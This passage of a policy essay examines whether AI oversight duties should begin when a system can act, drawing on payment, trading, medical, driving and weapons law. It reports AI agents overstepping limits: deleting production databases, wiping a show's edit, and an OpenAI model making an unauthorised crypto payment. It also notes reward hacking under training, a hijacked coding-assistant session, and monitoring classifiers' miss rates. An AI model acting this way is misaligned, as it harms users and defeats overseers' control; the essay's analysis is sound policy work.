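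The data was recovered in the Replit and PocketOS cases. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and the show could not air. If the report is accurate, this is a clear example of software without a body taking an irreversible action.

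People can also discover an action too late to intervene. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model under test in June 2026 made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September. After this and other incidents, the company blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which limited what they could do without changing the models.

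It is hard to tell how common such incidents are. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record, which lists 59 incidents since July 2025. Half of them took 70 days or more to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. Cyera, another security company, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The two firms evidently count different things, and both have a commercial interest in the problem. These counts also cannot show that agents are more dangerous than chatbots, because they leave out how many of each people use and how much harm chatbots do.

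### Harm from advice alone

The main objection to an action-based trigger is that a system can do grave harm with words. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI presented it as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

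A court may reject these allegations, but none of the alleged harms requires a system to send a payment, delete a file or call a tool. A rule that applied only to systems with the power to take such actions would not cover a chatbot that did everything described in the complaints.

The suits also challenge the assumption behind the trigger that the reader acts as a safeguard. A clerk can check a recommendation against the company's books, but a child in distress, or an adult whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged for weeks, has nothing to check an answer against. The person who is supposed to catch the error is also the person it will hurt, and often nobody else sees the conversation.

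Advice can also reach an enormous number of people. Suppose, again for illustration, that a chatbot has a million conversations about health in a month, that one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and that 90% of the people who receive a dangerous answer ignore it. Ten people would still follow dangerous advice that month. In the formula, N and h can both be large for a system that never acts. A system that only gives advice can also have the greater volume that made version C look so much worse than version A.

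In other cases, the person reading the model's output wants to cause harm. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes what Google's threat researchers called the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal planning a mass attack with an exploit developed using AI. The exploit targeted a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about. Google's researchers worked with the company concerned to disrupt the plan. A model can give such help without any tools of its own, and requiring a human to act on its output offers no protection if that human is the attacker.

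Instructions for making a biological weapon raise the same problem in a more extreme form. One competent reader could be enough to cause the harm, so counting errors or capping the number of steps would achieve little. The danger comes from the information the model can and will provide, and removing its tools would leave most of that danger in place.

Even skilled, well-intentioned people can accept bad advice. In an intrusion that Mandiant investigated, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a software package the attacker had poisoned. Accepting the recommendation let malicious software spread across about 100 of the company's code repositories. The assistant helped carry out its own recommendation, so this was not purely a case of advice, but the chance to refuse the recommendation did not protect the company.

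Persuasion is the hardest harm to fit into a rule about actions. A chatbot that slightly shifts a voter's opinion has not changed a bank balance or a database, and the voter may be content with the conversation. The same small shift across millions of people could decide an election. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A reviewer who examined one conversation might find a few doubtful claims, but would not see the cumulative effect.

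### Do other triggers answer the objection?

A supporter of the action-based trigger can reply that no single trigger has to cover every danger, because different dangers call for different duties. A spending limit or a 48-hour undo period would not help a child who receives harmful advice about suicide, and testing how a chatbot responds to people in crisis would not have saved PocketOS's database. It makes sense to tie each duty to the fact that makes it useful, so the power to send payments could trigger payment controls, and an audience of children could trigger duties to protect them.

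A separate trigger could cover dangerous knowledge, based on tests of what a model can help people do. Anthropic already applies something like this voluntarily. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards applied whether or not a customer connected the model to any tools. Other triggers could be based on computing power or a developer's revenue.

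This reply rebuts the claim that an action-based trigger is useless because it misses harmful advice. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't detect burglars. The incidents at Replit and PocketOS had practical remedies that applied to actions, and those remedies are worthwhile however the suits against OpenAI end.

The reply does not support the stronger proposal that oversight should begin only when a system can act. Under that rule, a chatbot for teenagers would be exempt from oversight until somebody gave it a tool, while a program that could move £10 between two accounts would be subject to it from the start. A provider could also use the rule as a defence, by presenting a product as "advisory only" and implying that the law considers such products safe. Other triggers would protect nobody until a legislature enacted them. If a country adopted the action-based rule first and never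 added the others, its law would leave out some of the gravest harms.

The power to act is therefore a good enough reason to impose certain duties, but a product that lacks it should not escape all duties for that reason alone. Some products would come under several triggers. A general-purpose assistant that talks to teenagers and makes purchases, for example, could cause harm through both its conversations and its actions, so it would need protections for each.

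### The older debate about tools and agents

Researchers concerned with much more powerful AI were debating a similar distinction years before language models could call tools. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a research organisation trying to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool presents its findings to a person who decides what to do.

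Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does not drive the car. He suggested that even extremely capable AI might take this form and so avoid many of the dangers that the organisation feared. His distinction is close to the one between advisory and acting systems, and it depends on the same safeguard, a person able to judge the recommendation. A driver who sees a closed road can ignore the map, but a finance minister who receives a thousand-page plan for the economy from a system that knows far more than any adviser has much less basis for judging it.

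In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems built as tools would become agents, for two reasons. First, a person who must approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act will tend to beat a competitor that does not. Second, a system that can choose its own experiments, data and calculations can learn more than one that waits for a person to supply them. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and try again, which a model that only writes code cannot do.

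Events since then mostly support the economic argument. Mandiant describes a shift in a single year from advisory tools under human guidance to systems that carry out whole operations. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code also show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new ones. But companies can resist the economic pressure. After its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit set out to offer a mode in which the agent cannot act, and Railway made deletions through its API easier to undo.

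If Gwern is right that competition pushes companies to give their systems more power to act, voluntary restraint will not last, and it makes sense for legal duties to begin when a system gains that power. But costly duties would also give companies a reason to stay just short of that threshold, and the cheapest way to do so is to employ someone who clicks "approve" without reading what the system proposes.

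*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) revived the case for AI that does not act. It proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would develop theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. The system would help people do research. It could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm. Other software could then block the action if that chance was too high.

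Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' proposal differs from Karnofsky's because they do not think taking away a system's tools is enough. They worry about goals a model may acquire in training, particularly when developers reward it for results. Forlini quotes a September 2026 essay in which Bengio offers such an explanation for misconduct by OpenAI's agents. If a scoring program fails to detect successful cheating, it rewards the cheating, which makes cheating more likely next time. Bengio and colleagues would instead train a system to explain the world, without rewarding it for changing anything.

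Bengio and colleagues therefore draw the line in a different place than an action-based trigger would. Under that trigger, a model that had learned to pursue a goal but had no tools would still be an advisory system, though they would worry that it might manipulate people through its answers. A Scientist AI with no goals would become part of an acting system if a company wrote a script that carried out its answers automatically. An inspector can find the script by examining the deployment, but finding out whether a model has goals is much harder. This favours the action-based trigger as a legal rule, even if Bengio and colleagues are right about the deeper danger.

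## How have older rules separated acting from advising?

Legislators and regulators had to separate advice from action long before language models could call tools. In payments, trading, medicine, driving and weapons, they imposed heavier duties on software that does something a person would otherwise do. They disagreed about what counts as acting, and especially about whether the lighter rules should still apply when a person watches the system or approves its actions.

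### Payments: reading an account or starting a payment

The closest precedent for the accounts assistant is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called PSD2. It covers firms that connect to a customer's account at a bank they don't run. An account information service is "an online service to provide consolidated information on one or more payment accounts", such as an app that shows balances from three banks on one screen. A payment initiation service starts a payment order from the account at the customer's request.

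| | Firm that only reads account data | Firm that starts payments |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Registration, with a shorter application | Full authorisation as a payment institution |
| Minimum capital | None | €50,000 |
| Insurance or a similar guarantee | For unauthorised or fraudulent access to the data, or use of it | For unauthorised payments and related liabilities |
| Measure of size used in setting the cover | Number of clients | Value of the payments started |
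| Limits on conduct | May open only the accounts the customer designates | May not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment |

Both kinds of firm need the customer's explicit consent and must protect the customer's login details. The €50,000 is less than half the €125,000 that the directive requires from firms that carry out transfers themselves. A firm that only starts payments is never allowed to hold the customer's money, so it cannot lose customers' deposits.

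A firm that provides a payment initiation service needs authorisation, capital and insurance even though the customer has agreed to the payment. One reason may be that the customer generally cannot revoke the order after giving the firm consent to start it.

PSD2 also sets the burden of proof in a dispute. The bank normally refunds an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the firm that started the payment must compensate the bank if the firm was liable. That firm has to prove that its part of the process worked. A record that somebody used the customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. The same problem would arise with an AI agent, because its logs can contain a valid credential even if nobody wanted the payment. Newer payment protocols for agents are meant to address this.

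These duties apply to firms that provide payment services as a business. A company that used version C of the accounts assistant to pay its own invoices through its own bank would probably not need a licence. A firm that offered version C to other companies and started payments from their accounts would probably need one, even if the software were identical.

PSD2 has had mixed results. The agreed text for its successor, in the Council of the European Union's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), calls the directive largely successful but criticises uneven enforcement, which gave firms a reason to choose lenient countries. Both kinds of firm also had trouble buying the compulsory insurance, so the new rules would let them hold extra capital instead. The Council's text for a companion regulation notes that the two services increased competition less than legislators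 had hoped.

According to an April 2026 compromise text from the Council of the European Union, payment firms may also have redesigned their businesses to fit exclusions from PSD2, often without asking a regulator whether they qualified. This complaint is about the exclusions in general, not specifically the line between reading and paying, but it suggests that companies would do something similar under an action-based trigger if they could decide for themselves that their products only advise. The new rules would require firms to notify the authorities of relevant activities.

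The review kept the distinction. The compromise text keeps the €50,000 requirement because no evidence showed it to be inadequate, and it keeps the lighter registration for firms that only read data. *The new EU payments rulebook*, a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, adds that neither kind of firm will need the winding-up plan that the new directive requires from other applicants.

These successor rules, a third directive and a directly applicable regulation, were not yet law in early November 2026. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, and that a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication remained. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so PSD2's rules will continue to govern payments for some time.

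### Trading: who decides the details of an order

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines details of an order "with limited or no human intervention". These details include whether to place the order, when, at what price and in what quantity. Software that only routes orders to an exchange does not count because it determines none of these details, even though it acts on the world.

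A program that only tells a trader which shares look cheap also falls outside the heavier rules. The technical standards under MiFID II exempt an algorithm from their testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and a person then executes the orders manually.

A firm that engages in algorithmic trading must notify its regulator, test its algorithms and set limits on the orders they can send. It must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. It must also have what the standards call "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, though this does not reverse completed trades.

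The United States put similar duties at a different point, where brokers have or provide direct access to an exchange. The market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies whether a person or a program composed the order. The broker must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. It must keep those controls under its direct control, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

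Knight Capital, a large American broker, was subject to this rule when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes how the events unfolded.

1. Knight wrote new code for its order router, the software that sent customers' orders to exchanges in smaller pieces. The code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.
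2. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.
3. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the function no longer stopped when it had filled an order.
4. Staff looked for the fault while trading continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.
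5. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unintended positions worth roughly $6.65 billion.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to any control that could stop an order.

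Knight's router contained nothing resembling modern AI, so an oversight rule based on a model's intelligence or training would not have applied to it. The market-access rule did apply, but it did not prevent the loss. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for violating the rule, in the first case of its kind, and investors had to rescue the firm with about $400 million. A duty to maintain controls works only if someone checks whether the controls are connected before they are needed.

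A later case shows why a person at the keyboard cannot adequately replace a hard limit. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and instead created one worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million.

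### Medicine: whether a clinician can check the reasoning

In American medical law, the important question is whether a professional can check the software's reasoning. Software that diagnoses or treats disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that supports clinicians from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

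1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
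4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with published drug interactions, and shows the doctor the relevant guideline, could meet all four criteria. A program that marks a possible tumour on a scan fails the first, even though it only advises and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Much of the AI the FDA has authorised is of this kind. Software that advises patients directly fails the third, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it reaches the person it could hurt.

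The FDA's January 2026 guidance loosened its reading of the third criterion. Under the 2022 version, software could count as a device because it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The fourth criterion is still demanding, because the FDA expects developers to explain the software's logic, data and limitations in terms the clinician can understand, and a clinician in an emergency may have no time to review the explanation.

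A system's advice can be inaccurate even when a doctor has the power to overrule it. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis warning model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, without FDA review. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on the records of more than 27,000 patients and reported in 2021 that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases, while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Staff could ignore false alerts, but they had no alert to review when the model missed a case.

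Utah has gone further by letting AI take a medical action. Under a pilot announced in January 2026, a system from Doctronic can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. The patient answers questions about their condition, and the system either renews the prescription or refers them to a clinician. The state's office for AI policy waived some ordinary rules to allow this.

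The pilot does not let the system start a new treatment or renew painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system renews prescriptions in that class on its own. The company also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, similar to the insurance PSD2 requires of firms that start payments.

Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But the pilot involves renewals, which depend less on a diagnosis than on noticing that a patient's circumstances have changed, for example because of a pregnancy or a new medicine. Agreement with doctors in urgent care is little evidence of that ability. The American Medical Association warned that using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients. The review of the first 250 renewals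 should provide more relevant evidence than the company's test.

### Driving: who has to watch the road

J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, classes some cars that steer and brake by themselves as aids to a human driver, even though such cars are acting by any ordinary definition. It divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and its most important legal boundary is between levels 2 and 3.

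At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches for hazards, supervises the system and corrects its mistakes at once. At level 3, the system performs the whole driving task under the conditions it was built for, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The user may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when alerted. The levels differ in whether the driver or the system must watch for hazards, even though the motors and brakes may do exactly the same work at both.

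J3016 only classifies systems and imposes no duties, but legislators have based rules on the same boundary. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which applies in places including Europe and Japan, requires a level 3 system to detect hazards, check that the driver is available and record when it was in control. If the system needs the driver to take over, it must normally give at least ten seconds' notice before it begins to stop the car. A level 2 system doesn't have to give this notice, since the driver is supposed to be watching already.

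Cars below the boundary still face oversight. In the United States, they can be recalled like any other car, and since 2021 the federal road-safety agency has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving systems at level 2 or above.

The assumption that a level 2 driver will keep watching has held up worst. In April 2024 the agency closed a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part, and concluded that the system's checks on attention were too weak for what Autopilot let drivers do. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks. Experiments on how readily people defer to software also cast doubt on the assumption.

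Classing the driver as supervisor also did not settle who was responsible. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. The driver had accepted blame, but the jury evidently thought a company should answer for how people actually use a system they are supposed to supervise.

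### Weapons: who selects the target

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless somebody stops it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the operator chose is semi-autonomous, despite its speed and destructive power.

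The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo realistic testing and to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are some autonomous ones, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for a person to handle.

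Software that recommends targets but cannot fire is not a weapon system under these definitions. Critics consider this a serious gap, because a person can approve a list of targets almost as quickly as a machine can produce it. Their main example comes from Israel, which the American directive does not bind. In April 2024 the Israeli +972 Magazine reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

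If that error rate held for the whole list, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Israel's military disputed the account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

Defenders of the American approach reply that the directive was not meant to govern every use of software in war. The law of armed conflict applies to a strike no matter how the commander found the target, so the commander must still distinguish combatants from civilians and take precautions to avoid harming civilians. Military lawyers and rules of engagement also constrain targeting. On this view, extending the directive to anything that informs a decision would cover maps, radar and intelligence databases, and would distract from weapons that can attack targets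 nobody has chosen.

The reply shows that advice about targets is subject to law, but it does not fully answer the critics. They object that nobody must test the recommendation software as rigorously as the weapon, even though the software may determine who dies. If officers really spend 20 seconds on each name, whether they meet their legal duty to take precautions depends largely on the software's accuracy. A separate duty to test the software and record how long people spend on its recommendations would be a better remedy than calling it a weapon.

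### What the five rules share and where they conflict

Having a body is not the deciding factor in any of the five rules. Payment and trading software has no body, and cars and missiles have one whichever side of the line they fall on. Each rule also concerns a specific kind of decision or action, such as starting a payment or selecting a target, so a regulator does not have to define acting in general.

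| Field | What keeps a system under the lighter rules | What still applies there |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | The firm only reads account data | Registration, insurance and consent |
| Trading | A person executes the orders | The firm's general duties under financial law |
| Medicine | A clinician can review the basis for the advice, and the software meets the other criteria | Professional duties and liability, but no device regulation |
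| Driving | The driver watches the road | Safety recalls and crash reports |
| Weapons | An operator selects the targets | Testing and human judgment for weapons, and the law of armed conflict for everything |

Most of these rules reduce advisers' duties without removing them. Even a firm that only reads bank balances must register and carry insurance. Advice can also be regulated in its own right, as in the UK, where firms need permission to give many kinds of financial advice. Like the controls on doctors and judges, these rules are a better precedent for placing extra duties on systems that act than for exempting those that only advise.

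The rules conflict over version B of the accounts assistant, which prepares payments and waits for a person to approve them. If a firm offered it as a service that started payments from customers' bank accounts, the payments rule would impose the heavier duties even though a person approves the payments. Under the weapons rule, an operator's choice of each target would be a reason for lighter duties. Driving law accepts even less human involvement, since the person only has to watch and intervene, not approve each turn of the wheel.

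The rules also differ in what they require of the person whose involvement qualifies a system for lighter treatment. The medical exemption depends on whether the software gives a clinician enough information to disagree with it. The weapons directive classifies systems by who selects the target, and J3016 by who is supposed to watch the road, so neither classification changes if the operator has only 20 seconds to decide or the driver is looking at a phone. A drafter who wanted to exempt version B could adapt the medical test by requiring evidence that the approver sees the invoice, understands why the system proposes to pay it and has time to refuse.

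## When does advice amount to action?

If people always follow a system's recommendations, it can have the same effect as a system that acts. Version B of the accounts assistant, which prepares payments and waits for approval, is therefore hard to classify from its design alone. The distinction between advice and action is unclear when a person approves without checking, when a recommendation settles the outcome in practice, when a company decides for itself that its tool only advises, or when another program or a hired worker carries out the output.

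### Approving without checking

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are routine and safe. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. They seem to read these plans before deciding, though they may reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous.

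Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though nothing dangerous would actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

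The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers can leave an agent running for longer if it doesn't stop for approval. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% was far below the 80% assumed for the clerk in the earlier calculation of expected losses. At 10,000 payments a month, a clerk with the testers' catch rate would let through losses of £86,400, compared with £100,000 if nobody checked. A clerk may be better at spotting a bad invoice than the testers were at spotting a bad command, but at that rate version B would be barely safer than a version that paid everything by itself.

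Anthropic responded by relying less on the user. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Auto mode makes Claude Code more clearly a system that acts rather than advises, and these figures suggest it also makes Claude Code safer.

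The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. But a law that treated any human approval as safer than any automated check would overestimate many of the people who now click "approve".

Approval fatigue comes from a long series of requests, but automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, can occur even when people have only a few cases to consider. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a single-blind randomised trial, tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which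 about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while some of the other group's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Physicians who received them averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% in the other group. These averages differ by 11.6 percentage points, but Patel gives the effect as 14, probably because of a statistical adjustment. Accuracy for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower than in the other group.

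Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the gap may reflect the benefit of the correct suggestions as well as the harm of the wrong ones. The trial was also small. But if the errors made no difference in the three unaffected cases, the gap in the other three would have been about 23 points. These physicians had medical expertise, training in AI and complete freedom to reject the suggestions. Most people who approve a system's output do not have all three advantages.

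### When a score settles the outcome

A recommendation can determine the outcome even if the organisation receiving it is formally free to ignore it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses.

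A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which details it had used or how it weighted them. It also presented itself as an adviser, saying that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

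The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 applies if three conditions hold, and the Court found that SCHUFA's score met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
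2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score did, because a computer produced it from personal data.
3. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, even if a bank then refuses the loan, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on the score.

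The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. Article 22 comes with a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ that information, and the bank generally wouldn't have it to give. In February 2025, in a case involving another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

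Credit scores can still be lawful after the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. If banks had looked at applicants' incomes and then lent to 40% of those with low scores, the same score might have been only advice. The judgment does not specify how often lenders must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it.

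This complicates an action-based trigger. SCHUFA could not have learned whether it was making decisions by examining its own software, because the answer depended on how its customers used its scores. A provider that sells a recommendation system to 50 companies might be an adviser to some and the effective decision-maker for others. But the problem is manageable, because a regulator can measure how often customers refuse people with low scores.

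### Companies that classify their own tools

If a rule depends on how much a recommendation matters, somebody has to judge that, and often only the company that uses the tool has the evidence. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion, illustrates this problem. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice. The audit compares how the tool scores or selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

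New York City defines "substantially assist" narrowly. According to *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a guide from the compliance company FairNow, a tool counts if its output is the only or most significant criterion, or if it overrides a human decision. An employer that considers its interviews more important than the software's score can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing.

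*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what employers did after the law took effect. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (fewer than 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The study could not show that the others were breaking the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or is ignoring its duties.

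The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). According to the comptroller's newsletter, the city had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose that they used AI (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). In one group of 32 companies, the city found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible ones (AI Audits USA, *Local Law 144 statistics*). The city has promised more active enforcement, but it will still have to find employers that have exempted themselves without telling anyone.

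California and Colorado worded their rules differently, and both sets take effect on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls their thresholds "vastly different".

| Place | Wording | How much the software must matter |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | "Substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Its output is the only or most significant criterion, or overrides a person |
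| California | "Replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | It takes over all or most of the person's role in deciding |
| Colorado | "Materially influence" a consequential decision | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |

Suppose a program ranks 200 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and interviews five people. In New York, the employer could argue that the interviews matter most. In California, it could argue that the recruiter still makes the decision, although that argument is weak for the 180 people whose applications nobody read. Colorado's wording would probably cover the program, because the ranking affected who had a chance at the job.

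The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways software can influence an outcome, and excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses". The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase in its exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions.

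The state still had to decide how much influence is material. In August 2026, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under the first, the law covers any output whose effect was more than trifling or incidental, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output can fall outside the law if independent information played a significantly larger role. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, judges that the second standard would make the law easier for companies to avoid.

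Both standards presume influence if a decision-maker saw a recommendation about somebody, or used it to screen the data, and then reached a result consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the stricter standard, for example, it could produce a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before the software's output was available. The presumption is a practical answer to the problem in New York because a company could no longer escape the law merely by asserting that a person decides.

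Business groups object to the breadth of Colorado's approach. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, calls the threshold "significantly lower" than California's. It wants general-purpose AI tools to be presumed outside the law if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. The attorney general published a revised draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a narrower presumption of influence.

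CCIA reasonably worries that a law with too low a threshold would require paperwork for almost any software an office uses. But full authority to reject advice is a poor test of whether a person really decides. The physicians in Pakistan could reject any of ChatGPT's suggestions, but their diagnoses were still worse when the suggestions were wrong.

Colorado's law leaves some room for self-classification too. It exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. But a two-line summary of a job application can settle the decision by leaving out the applicant's most relevant experience. The law also exempts some consumer chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy prohibits such use. Such a policy is easy to write, so how well the exemption works depends on whether anyone checks how people use the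 chatbot.

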